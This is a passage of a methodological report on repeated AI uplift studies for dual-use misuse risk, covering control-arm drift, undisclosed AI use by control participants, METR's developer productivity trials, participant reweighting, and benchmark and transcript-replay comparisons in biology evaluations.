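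Exposure to AI answers also depends on participants' location and search engine. In 2025, Aral and colleagues found no AI Overviews in France. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found AI answers on 97.0% of English test queries on Google but on only 4.0% of English queries on the Chinese search engine Baidu. Moving a series from Boston to Paris would change its control condition even if both waves took place in the same month.

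The benefit of these answers is less clear. Aral and colleagues cite two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a search result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview and 15% of pages without one. Their data are observational, but if many people stop at the summary, a control participant could lose days in the laboratory because of a wrong answer.

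AI can reach the control arm through other websites as well as through search. The Active Site trial let control participants read Reddit but blocked Reddit Answers, an AI tool. People also write web pages with AI, and no site filter can reliably remove them. Resources other than AI, such as better laboratory videos, could also raise the control group's performance. Hong and colleagues report that both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

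Researchers can measure some of this drift with little effort by saving wave 1 participants' searches and running them again in each later wave, from the same place and with a fresh browser. They can record how many searches produce an AI answer and whether the answer contains what the task requires. This shows how the control condition has changed, but not how much the change helps people.

### The boiling-frog problem

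Suppose the control arm has the ordinary internet in both waves, and the success rates are as follows:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control level | 20% | 50% |
| Assisted level | 40% | 70% |
| Uplift | 20 points | 20 points |

Uplift has not changed, but if 1,000 people attempted the task with AI, 700 would now succeed instead of 400. A government that tracked only uplift would see no reason to prepare for the additional 300 successes.

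Paskov and colleagues explain that the reference point can move as open models improve and everyday tools start to include AI. One practitioner warned of this "boiling frog" problem, named after the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heating water because it doesn't notice the change.

The assisted level alone would also be misleading. It rose by 30 points, but so did the control level, so the new AI system may not have caused any of the rise. Readers therefore need both levels and the difference.

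An extra arm can help explain why the control level rose. Suppose search results contained hardly any AI in wave 1, and in wave 2 the researchers add a group with all AI blocked, including the answers in search. If 25% of that group succeed, AI in the ordinary internet adds 25 points (50 − 25) and the system under test adds another 20 (70 − 50). The total contribution of AI has grown from 20 points to 45. The remaining 5 points of the rise in the control level come from something else, such as better videos or more skilled participants.

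The same problem can arise when a company compares each new model with the one before it. Suppose the company requires extra safeguards if a model adds 10 percentage points to its predecessor's success rate. Six models in a row could each add 5 points, for a total of 30, without triggering the rule. The company could prevent this by also setting a limit on the success rate with AI assistance, or on the gain over a fixed baseline.

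### Which comparison suits which decision

Paskov and colleagues report that some studies give the control arm only basic search or tools without AI, while others provide human experts or alternative software. They conclude that the right control depends on the research question, and their interviewees suggest consulting the people who will use the result.

The choice can matter more than the difference between two models. Suppose researchers test one new model, with which 70% of people succeed, against four controls in the same wave:

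| Control | Control level | Uplift | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | 25% | 45 points | How far AI as a whole has raised the risk, and what defences to build |
| The internet as it now is, without chatbots | 50% | 20 points | Whether access to this system needs stricter control than ordinary browsing |
| Best open-weight model | 60% | 10 points | Whether withholding the new model would prevent much harm |
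| Last generation's model | 62% | 8 points | Whether replacing the old model with the new one needs more safeguards |

All four uplift figures are correct, although the largest is more than five times the smallest.

A control group with no AI is the best reference for long-term change because its definition can stay the same as AI products change. It is also the least realistic control, since few people planning harm would avoid AI. Researchers have to block a growing number of tools to maintain it, and recruitment is harder because some people refuse to work without AI.

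"The internet as it now is" needs a more exact definition, because the internet now includes free chatbots. If the control group may use them, the study measures what the new model adds to everything already available. This is close to what a company needs to know before a release, but the result depends on which chatbots participants choose. If the protocol excludes chatbots but allows AI answers in search, the study measures what a dedicated assistant adds to ordinary browsing.

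An open-weight control is useful for release decisions because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a new commercial model adds little beyond the open-weight one, keeping it off the market may prevent little harm. This argument can become circular, though, because the developer of the next open-weight model could cite the commercial model as evidence that the capability is already available. Capability could then keep rising with no single release appearing to add much. Novices may also be unable to install a large model, so the control arm should get a working version unless the study is also measuring the difficulty of installation.

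The previous generation's model is the natural control for an upgrade if people could otherwise keep using it. In a series, the bridging arm can serve as this control, so no extra arm is needed. It shouldn't be the only control, because the model in it changes with every release.

The sample size also has to suit the comparison. Researchers need about 20 people per arm to detect an uplift of 45 points but over 600 to detect one of 8 points, by the approximate formula used earlier. A study with 50 people per arm would probably find a significant effect if the control group had no AI, but not if it had last generation's model. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could choose the older model as the control, so researchers should specify the main control in the protocol before anyone sees the data.

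If the series tracks the overall state of risk, the main control group should probably use an internet with as much AI removed as possible. A smaller arm using the current internet would show how much help people get from AI without looking for it. For a release decision, the comparison with existing models matters more, and the reduced-AI arm provides long-term context.

### Secret AI use by the control arm

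Control participants may also break the rules by using AI. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a patient in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't obtain the experimental drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. The expert expected cheating to be especially common when the control arm has internet access.

If a share *s* of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI arm, then

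measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − *s*)

If the true success rate is 20% without AI and 40% with it, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, the control group's success rate rises to 24%. Measured uplift then falls from 20 percentage points to 16.

Changes in secret use can also hide a trend. Suppose true uplift rises from 20 to 25 points between two waves, while secret use rises from 5% to 24% because AI has become a habit. Measured uplift is then 19 points in both waves (20 × 0.95 in wave 1 and 25 × 0.76 in wave 2).

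Excluding control participants who secretly used AI may not help, because they are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 20 of 100 control participants used AI and would all have failed without it, while another 20 succeeded without AI. Excluding the AI users gives a control success rate of 25% (20 of 80), but the rate would have been 20% if nobody had used AI. If 40% of the AI group succeeded, uplift would then appear to be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

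It is better to keep everyone in their assigned arm for the main result, and then publish a correction:

$$\text{corrected uplift} = \frac{\text{measured uplift}}{u_A - u_C}$$

Here *u*ₐ is the share of the AI arm that used AI and *u*꜀ is the share of the control arm that did. In the first example, this gives 16/(1 − 0.2) = 20 points. The correction estimates the effect on people who use AI when the study offers it and otherwise don't. It assumes that secret users had help as good as the AI arm's, which is doubtful if they used a free model that refuses biology questions. It also requires an accurate estimate of how many people broke the rules.

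Prevention is therefore preferable, but each of the available measures leaves gaps:

- Managed devices, such as restricted laptops, let researchers control which software people can use. They have no effect on a participant's own phone at home.
- Site blocking can remove chatbots and AI answers in search, but the list of blocked tools needs constant updating. Xu and colleagues note that Google periodically changes the underlying code of its results page, so a filter that hides AI Overviews could stop working without warning. Researchers should test it every day.
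- Logs can reveal a forbidden site or a failed filter, but only on the devices and network that the researchers monitor.
- Penalty-free disclosure after the study can reveal use that the logs missed. People are more likely to be honest if they have already been paid and an admission cannot cost them anything.
- Separate schedules reduce the chance that someone in the AI arm passes on advice. If one arm always works in the morning and the other in the afternoon, however, the time of day could affect the results, so the arms should swap regularly.

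Some undisclosed AI use is accidental. Xu and colleagues warn that many people may not realise that AI wrote the answer at the top of a search page. A participant could therefore read AI answers for weeks and still truthfully report never knowingly using AI, so researchers need logs as well as a survey.

Paskov and colleagues note that rewarding good performance makes a study more realistic but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Several of their interviewees preferred rewarding participants for following the rules over relying on surveillance alone. Researchers could, for example, offer control participants a free AI subscription after the study.

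The Active Site trial combined most of these measures. Participants worked on the study's laptops and smartphones. The researchers blocked all known AI tools for the control arm on the devices and the network, including AI answers in search, which Zhang and colleagues also switched off. Tracking software recorded which programs and websites people used. Both arms attended morning and afternoon sessions, in separate spaces. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol.

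In Active Site's exit survey, 65 of the 76 control participants said they never used an AI tool during the study. Two said they used one once, two said they used one in up to a quarter of sessions, and seven did not answer. Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis without the four who admitted using AI and reached the same conclusions.

Even if all seven who gave no answer had used AI, only 11 of 76, about 14%, would have broken the rule. If those 11 had benefited as much as the AI arm, the 13.6-point gap in cell culture would have been about 16 points had they not used AI. So rule-breaking can't explain the small effects in the trial unless far more people cheated than admitted it.

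Secret AI use in the control group may be harder to keep this low in later waves. Between the second and eighth weeks, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who use AI every day may be tempted to use it from the start, so each wave needs its own survey and its own estimate of how many people broke the rules.

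## Comparing participants recruited in different years

Some people who use AI every day will not join a trial that might make them work without it. METR's attempt to repeat its trial of software developers failed mainly for this reason, and it is the clearest example so far of a repeated protocol breaking down. METR was measuring productivity, not misuse, but any uplift study that recruits in two different years can have the same problems.

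### METR's first developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made 16 experienced developers faster. The developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

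The researchers randomised tasks, not people. Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. With AI, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, and Becker and colleagues fitted the model

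$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time due to AI is then *e*^β − 1. The forecast is in the model because it is a good guide to how hard a task is, which makes the estimate more precise. It also corrects for an accident of the coin flips, which put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. A plain comparison of averages has AI tasks taking 34% longer, but after this adjustment the figure is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

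The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues also noted that developers who relied heavily on AI might not sign up, because they would lose it on half their tasks. Nobody raised this while METR was recruiting, but after the trial one participant said they would probably not take part again for that reason.

### The repeat

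METR began the second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and METR again randomised each task after the developer had described it. These are the results that METR (2026) reports:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
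| Repeat, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that AI saved time, and it is easy to overlook. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it changed from a slowdown to a speed-up of about the same size.

Both intervals for the repeat include zero, so neither group clearly worked faster with AI. The effect of AI may still have changed between the trials. Tasks with AI took 1.19 times as long as tasks without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning developers. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 gives 0.69, a 31% improvement. If the two estimates are independent, the published intervals imply an improvement of about 5% to 50%, which excludes zero.

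However, that calculation compares the ten developers in the later trial with all 16 in the earlier one. If AI had slowed the six absent developers more than the others, some of the improvement would come from their absence. It would be better to compare the same ten people's results in both trials.

The new developers are also hard to compare with the original group because METR recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Becker and colleagues had found evidence that large, complex projects and developers' deep familiarity with them contributed to the original slowdown. Even the old tools might therefore have slowed the new group less than the first.

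METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### Which way each fault pushes the estimate

METR's main concern is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

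Withholding tasks in this way can reverse the measured trend. Suppose half of all tasks suit AI, half do not, and all take equally long without it. In wave 1, AI saves 20% of the time on the first kind and 5% on the second. Developers submit every task, so the average saving is 12.5%. In wave 2, better tools save 60% and 10%, so the true average is 35%. If developers now withhold every task that suits AI, the measured saving will be 10%, and AI will seem to have become less useful.

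Other faults also affected the repeat, and not all of them push the same way:

| What happened in the repeat | Effect on the estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Developers declined to work without AI | Too low, if AI would have helped them more than average |
| Participants withheld tasks they wanted to do with AI | Too low, if AI saves more time on those tasks |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too low, because keen AI users need more persuading to give it up |
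| Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI | Too low, if they gave up on the hardest ones |
| Participants did other work while agents ran | Too low if they counted the waiting time, too high if they left out time spent supervising |
| The quality of the finished work differed with AI | Too high if AI work was worse, too low if it was better |

The first two rows assume that developers can tell where AI will help. In the first trial, they were badly wrong about the average but better at ranking tasks. AI did not slow them down on the one-third of tasks where they forecast the largest time savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of data from the repeat, found a similar pattern. It estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5%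 on the others. The withheld tasks therefore probably had above-average savings.

TFD also makes a rough allowance for the missing data. The estimated speed-up is 6% across the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half the tasks and developers are missing, and that their gains are near the top of the observed range, TFD estimates a speed-up of about 20%. TFD states that this cannot correct for selection. Nobody can recover the missing results from the tasks that developers submitted. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is also the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. On the other hand, a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than TFD assumes for any task.

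METR concludes that its estimate of uplift is probably a lower bound. That seems right, though the way time was recorded and differences in quality could make the estimate too high. Even a reliable lower bound in each wave would not establish a trend, because the bound can fall further below the true uplift as people become more attached to AI.

### What METR proposed instead

METR listed six ways forward:

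- Run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the conditions.
- Study records of ordinary work, such as code that developers publish and transcripts of their AI sessions.
- Use questionnaires with more careful wording, together with studies of how people spend their time.
- Give everyone a fixed task instead of letting them choose.
- Test how well AI agents complete tasks on their own.
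- Randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person either always has AI or never does.

Most dual-use trials already assign the tasks and randomise people. The Active Site trial did both, so its participants could not hold back the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI. But METR acknowledges that randomising people makes refusal more likely, because people in the control arm must work without AI throughout the study. Randomising people also makes the estimates less precise for the same number of participants. METR's later fixed-task pilot avoided refusals by giving every participant a model, so it could not measure uplift over having no AI.

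Higher pay would help, but it becomes more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, the task that took two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $100 in the AI condition and $1,000 in the other. A study with a fixed time limit avoids this problem, though it may still need higher pay to attract people who dislike working without AI.

Questionnaires avoid refusals, but they rely on people's judgement of their own gains. In November 2026, METR published a review of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic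 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them and partly because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company.

### Changing AI literacy

Even if the same kinds of people agree to take part each time, later recruits may have higher AI literacy, meaning more skill at prompting an AI system, checking its answers and using its tools. One of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed, an AI company employee, expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it.

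It is plausible that developers gain more from AI as they practice with it, but the evidence from METR's trials is thin. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience was roughly 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Including that developer's tasks moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

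In a larger survey, METR asked 349 technical workers about AI between February and April 2026. Those who used it more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. This suggests that experience helps, but the gains are again self-reported, and the cause could run the other way, since people who find AI helpful have more reason to use it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

The respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, but agents for only seven. An entry questionnaire that asks how long someone has used AI could therefore miss the skill that matters in a study of agents.

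People may also get worse at working without AI. Becker and colleagues point out that experienced users could show a larger speed-up partly because their unaided skills have declined. Suppose the success rate with AI stays at 60% in two waves while the rate without it falls from 40% to 30%. Uplift rises from 20 to 30 percentage points because people have become more dependent on AI, but the risk of misuse has not grown, since they succeed no more often with AI than before.

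### When the mix of participants changes

Suppose AI gives light users an uplift of 10 percentage points and regular users an uplift of 30, in both waves. In wave 1, 20% of the participants are regular users. In wave 2, 70% are. The average uplift is

wave 1: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points

wave 2: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 points

Uplift has risen by 10 points, although neither the model nor the uplift within each group has changed. Researchers can remove this effect by reweighting wave 2 to match the wave 1 mix. Each person's weight is their group's share of wave 1 divided by its share of wave 2. Regular users get 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and light users get 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. The reweighted uplift is 14 points, so the apparent rise disappears. Researchers should reweight the success rates of both arms in the same way, because regular users may also perform differently from light users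 when they work without AI.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few light users now count for a lot. With weights *w*, the effective number of participants is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

An arm of 100 people, 70 of them regular users, is then worth only about 46.

In practice, uplift will probably change within the groups as well. Suppose that in wave 2 it is 15 points for light users and 40 for regular users. The average is then 32.5 points, 18.5 higher than in wave 1. With the wave 1 mix of users, the average would have risen by only 6 points, to 20, so the other 12.5 come from the new mix. If researchers change the mix first and the uplifts second, they attribute 10 points to the mix and 8.5 to the uplifts. The two calculations differ by 2.5 points because regular users became more numerous and their uplift also rose more than light users' did. Researchers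 should publish uplift for each group so that readers can do either calculation.

Whether to remove the effect of the mix depends on the question:

- To find out how much a new model adds for the same kind of user, remove it. In the first example the answer is that the model added nothing.
- To measure how much people can do today, keep it, because a population with more regular users really does gain more from AI. But the weights should come from the population of concern. If recruiters reached 70% regular users by advertising on AI forums, and the true share is 50%, the right figure is 20 points, not 24.
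- To judge a model that will stay in use for years, apply the mix expected later. If 90% of people will be regular users, average uplift would be 28 points. This is a projection, and it still leaves out any improvement within each group.

The groups can also change. A regular user in 2025 may have asked a chatbot a few questions a week, while a regular user in 2027 may run several agents every day. Reweighting by frequency of use treats them as the same. A bridging arm with the old model is a useful check. If literacy was all that changed and the weights captured it, uplift from that model after reweighting should be the same as in wave 1. If wave 2 has hardly any light users, weighting cannot reliably estimate what light users would have gained.

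### New or returning participants

Testing the same people in each wave limits changes in the mix of participants, but their AI literacy still changes between waves, and they have already practised the tasks. If that practice helps both arms equally, uplift in percentage points stays the same until the tasks become so easy that AI can add little. New versions of the tasks reduce the effect of practice, but general laboratory skill still carries over.

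The people who return are also not a random sample of those who took part before. Only 10 of METR's 16 did. Suppose 50 light users and 50 regular users take part in wave 1, with uplifts of 10 and 30 points, and the average is 20. Two years later, 40 of the light users come back, but only 20 of the regular users, because the rest will not risk having to work without AI. If nothing else has changed, average uplift is now

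(40 × 10 + 20 × 30) / 60 ≈ 16.7 points

One technique that Paskov and colleagues collected is reweighting for dropout. In this example, each light user who returns counts as 1.25 original participants (50/40) and each regular user as 2.5 (50/20), which brings the average back to 20. The correction works only if the regular users who returned gain as much from AI as those who stayed away. METR's experience suggests otherwise, since the people most attached to AI are the most likely to refuse to take part.

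For most series, it is probably best to recruit new participants for the main comparison and call back a few earlier ones for interviews or practice studies. Returning participants are better suited to questionnaires, which have no task to learn. METR wants to survey the same people again, partly to compare the gains they predicted with the ones they later report.

Dropout during a wave needs separate treatment. Suppose 20 of 100 control participants leave and 30 of the remaining 80 succeed. The success rate among those who stayed is 37.5%, but the rate for the whole arm would have been 30% if the 20 who left had all failed and 50% if they had all succeeded. If nobody leaves the AI arm and 60% of its members succeed, uplift is between 10 and 30 points. Researchers can publish this range next to their main estimate. Calculating it requires no assumptions about why people left, and if it widens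 from wave to wave, readers can see that the trend is becoming less reliable.

### Keeping recruitment comparable

Researchers can reduce most of these problems before a wave begins, starting with how they measure participants' experience. Because participants can misreport their experience, as one developer did with their hours using Cursor, a short practical test would be better than a questionnaire alone. Participants in every wave could use the same frozen open-weight model to solve a harmless problem. Some of the supplied material would contain a planted error, to test whether participants check it. Everyone should take the test before assignment, so that both arms get the same practice from it. Researchers also need a short test of skill without AI, to detect a decline in unaided ability.

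Researchers can use these scores to set quotas for each level of AI literacy. Equal quotas are a good choice if the right mix is uncertain. In the example, an arm with 50 light users and 50 regular users has an effective sample size of about 74 when reweighted to the wave 1 mix and about 86 when reweighted to the wave 2 mix. But light users will become harder to find, and quotas control only what researchers measure. Two groups with identical test scores may still differ in patience or motivation, particularly if one came from a university mailing list and the other from social media.

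Stratified randomisation means assigning people to arms separately within each level of literacy. Without it, chance can produce uneven arms. If 20 regular users take part and a coin flip assigns each one, at least 14 will land in the same arm about 12% of the time. Stratification prevents this and ensures that researchers can calculate uplift for each level. It doesn't correct for differences between waves, so a series also needs quotas or reweighting.

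Training can narrow the differences between participants. METR gave each developer in the first trial a 30-minute introductory call, and counted them as trained once they could get Cursor's agent to change a file and could accept and undo the change. When the tools change, a standard like this is easier to keep constant than a number of training hours. But it covers only basic skills, and no short course can replace months of practice. METR also sent some developers tips during the trial when it noticed an easy improvement. In a series of trials, the protocol should either rule out such help or specify exactly when staff may give it.

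Pay should stay constant relative to what participants could earn elsewhere, not only in dollars. METR cut its rate by two-thirds in the same trial where it changed the AI tools and the range of projects. It believes developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the selection, but it cannot say how much the lower pay contributed. Researchers who have to change the rate could randomly offer each candidate in one wave either the old or the new rate, then compare who accepts and how much AI helps them.

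Researchers should also record how many people they approached, how many refused, and why. A question before assignment about how willing people are to work without AI would help show whether the keenest AI users are disappearing from the sample.

### How far students and staff can stand in for the people of concern

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers for misuse studies. Paskov and colleagues report that studies instead use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers. A student in a paid trial stops when the session ends, whereas an attacker might continue for years or get help from others. The attacker would also have to hide the work. It is hard to say which difference matters most, so uplift among students is only a rough guide to uplift among attackers.

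Professionals in the relevant field may be too expensive to recruit. One interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Students know less than professionals, so they may learn more from AI, but they are also less able to notice its mistakes.

Company staff are easy to recruit and can test a model before release. They also tend to have opinions about their employer's product and far more practice with AI than the public. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects that these staff knew about its earlier finding that people overestimate such gains. Opinions affect a trial with scored tasks less than a survey, but familiarity with the model would still affect the results.

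An unrepresentative group distorts a trend less if it is unrepresentative in the same way each time. If students always gain 5 points more than the people of concern, the change between waves is still correct. But AI literacy may not rise at the same speed in both groups. Suppose the share of regular users goes from 70% to 90% among students, who started early, and from 20% to 70% among the people of concern. Using the earlier uplifts of 30 points for regular users and 10 for everyone else, average uplift rises from 24 to 28 points among students but from 14 to 24 among the people of concern. A study of students would detect only 4 points of the real 10-point increase.

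Researchers should therefore recruit the main group from the same kinds of places in every wave, and add a smaller group with a different background, such as working technicians or adults without a degree. If uplift rises at a similar rate in both, it is more likely to be rising in other groups too. Researchers should also publish the whole range of scores in each arm, because a few highly capable participants could gain a great deal while the average hardly moves. Paskov and colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than average effects.

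## Cheaper repeats between full studies

A full wave takes so long that its results describe old models by the time they are published. The Active Site trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, about eight months later. METR's fixed-task pilot compared two Claude models released about four months apart. At that pace, a developer would release two new models between the start of the trial and the paper.

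Findings about a model can also go out of date quickly. In an analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, researchers reran the original prompts for 50 documented quirks of language models on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after someone first described them. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and it measured quirks rather than uplift, but uplift findings probably don't last much longer.

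Researchers can fill the gaps between waves with cheaper measures. The simplest is to rerun a benchmark, which involves no participants. In transcript replay, researchers give a newer model the questions that earlier participants asked and score its answers, but they can't see how people would react to those answers. Simulated users are models that imitate both the questions and the reactions. Short trials at a computer use real people but don't require a laboratory.

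### Rerunning benchmarks on the model alone

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. SecureBio ran it repeatedly on a pre-release OpenAI model and reports a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%, higher than that of any human expert who had taken the test. A study with people could not produce a result before release at so little cost.

The 0.3-point margin is presumably so small because it covers only variation between runs on the same questions. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample of all the problems that could come up, the standard error is nearly 3 points. Two models are easier to compare when they answer the same questions, since a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

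Scores from different reports may not be comparable even when the test has the same name. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. SecureBio, however, describes its 52.0% as higher than the score of any leading model it had tested. SecureBio's figure is for the full set including images, so the other figures may come from a different version of the test or a different scoring rule. The novices also used models from 2025, so part of the gap between their 28% and the latest models' 61% comes from the models being newer.

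Old benchmarks lose their value as models master them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this at RAND with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. They found that many tasks no longer provide information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. A common version of the theory makes the chance of a correct answer

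$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The information that a question provides about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). At *P* = 50% that is 0.25*a*², and at *P* = 95% it is about 0.05*a*². So it takes about five questions of the easy kind to learn as much as from one that the model gets right half the time. An average over all the questions can therefore look almost flat while the model improves a lot on the hard ones.

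Developers keep adding tests, which improves coverage but makes successive models harder to compare. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, using raw experimental data instead of the tidy figures scientists select for papers. Later that month, Turner (2026) reviewed OpenAI's biology tests for a newer model in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* and found several he had not seen before. In one, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that academics have not yet published. Using unpublished results is an excellent defence against leaks, although 21 is a small number. To compare models on a new test, someone also has to run it on the previous model before the developer withdraws that model.

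Even a perfect benchmark series would measure only the model. In Merali's larger experiment, the models' own answers improved, but the quality of their users' work did not.

### What went wrong in the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial found no clear uplift in the laboratory, and people disagreed about why. Novices may have lacked hands-on skill that no text can teach, in which case better models would change little. Another possible explanation is that the mid-2025 models gave bad advice, and a repeat with newer models could then produce a very different result.

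*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND. The researchers reconstructed what participants did from the study's records and read their conversations with the models. They focused on how participants chose materials from a set the organisers supplied and a method for combining them, a step in the cloning task that people could do entirely at a computer. Anyone who chose wrongly would fail in the laboratory, however good their lab technique was.

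Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, and the right ones were only some of them. The laboratory notebooks showed that many of these participants then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded everyone by what they had used in their last attempt:

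| AI arm, cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

With the original coding, 12 of the 56 people who had made the right choice succeeded (21%), compared with 12 of 29 (41%) with the new coding. Twenty-seven people used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method, so at least 31 of the 60 had no chance of success in their last attempt.

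The transcripts help explain the wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, likewise told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

The 41% probably overestimates what everyone could do with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper figure because people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful. Participants were also coded by their last attempt, so someone who started with the right materials, failed because of clumsy handling, and then switched to the wrong ones counts as having chosen wrongly. Leaving these failures out of the group that chose correctly makes hands-on work look easier than it was.

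If all 60 people had chosen correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, the AI arm would have had about 25 successes, or 32% instead of 16%. The control arm's rate was 18%, so uplift would have been about 14 percentage points instead of slightly negative. Correct advice on this one step could have produced roughly that much uplift at most, unless it also encouraged more people to attempt the task.

These counts cover only the AI arm, so they cannot show whether people with ordinary internet access chose better or worse. But they weaken the claim that hands-on skill was the only barrier. If much of the failure happened at a computer, a better model could prevent it without anyone becoming more skilful in the laboratory.

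Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle low-quality prompts much better. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. The result on low-quality prompts matters because benchmark questions are usually complete and carefully worded, while a novice who is stuck often doesn't know which details to mention. A model that has improved mainly at handling vague questions could help novices much more than its benchmark scores suggest.

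### How to replay transcripts

To repeat this kind of comparison with each new model, researchers first choose the questions. They could take a random sample of everything participants asked, or only the questions that led to a decision that success depended on. A random sample represents the whole conversation better, but most of its questions may hardly matter. Whichever they choose, researchers should leave spelling mistakes and missing details as they are.

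Researchers then give each question to the new model several times, because its answers vary, and mix the new answers with the old ones so that graders don't know which model wrote which. Replay is one of the few comparisons that still work after a developer has retired a model, because the old model's answers are already in the transcripts. However, the old model answered each question only once, so researchers need many questions to average out the random variation in its answers.

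They also need questions from many people. If 77 participants contribute 20 questions each and the scores on one person's questions have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,540 questions provide about as much information as 320 independent ones. Adding more questions from the same people soon adds little.

Rewording questions before a replay, whether for privacy or clarity, can hide the differences between models that the replay is meant to detect. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* (2026) describes a benchmark outside biology that resembles a replay. Researchers took 450 questions about digital security and privacy from Reddit, rewrote them with a model's help, and scored the answers of 18 models against experts' checklists. The average score was about 82%. Within most model families, scores barely changed from one version to the next, and some newer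 versions did worse. Progress on this kind of advice may be slow, or the rewriting may have clarified the vague questions on which newer models do better.

The average also hid the failures that could do the most damage, since about one answer in ten scored below 65%. A replay should therefore report how often the advice would have caused a participant to fail, as well as the mean score.

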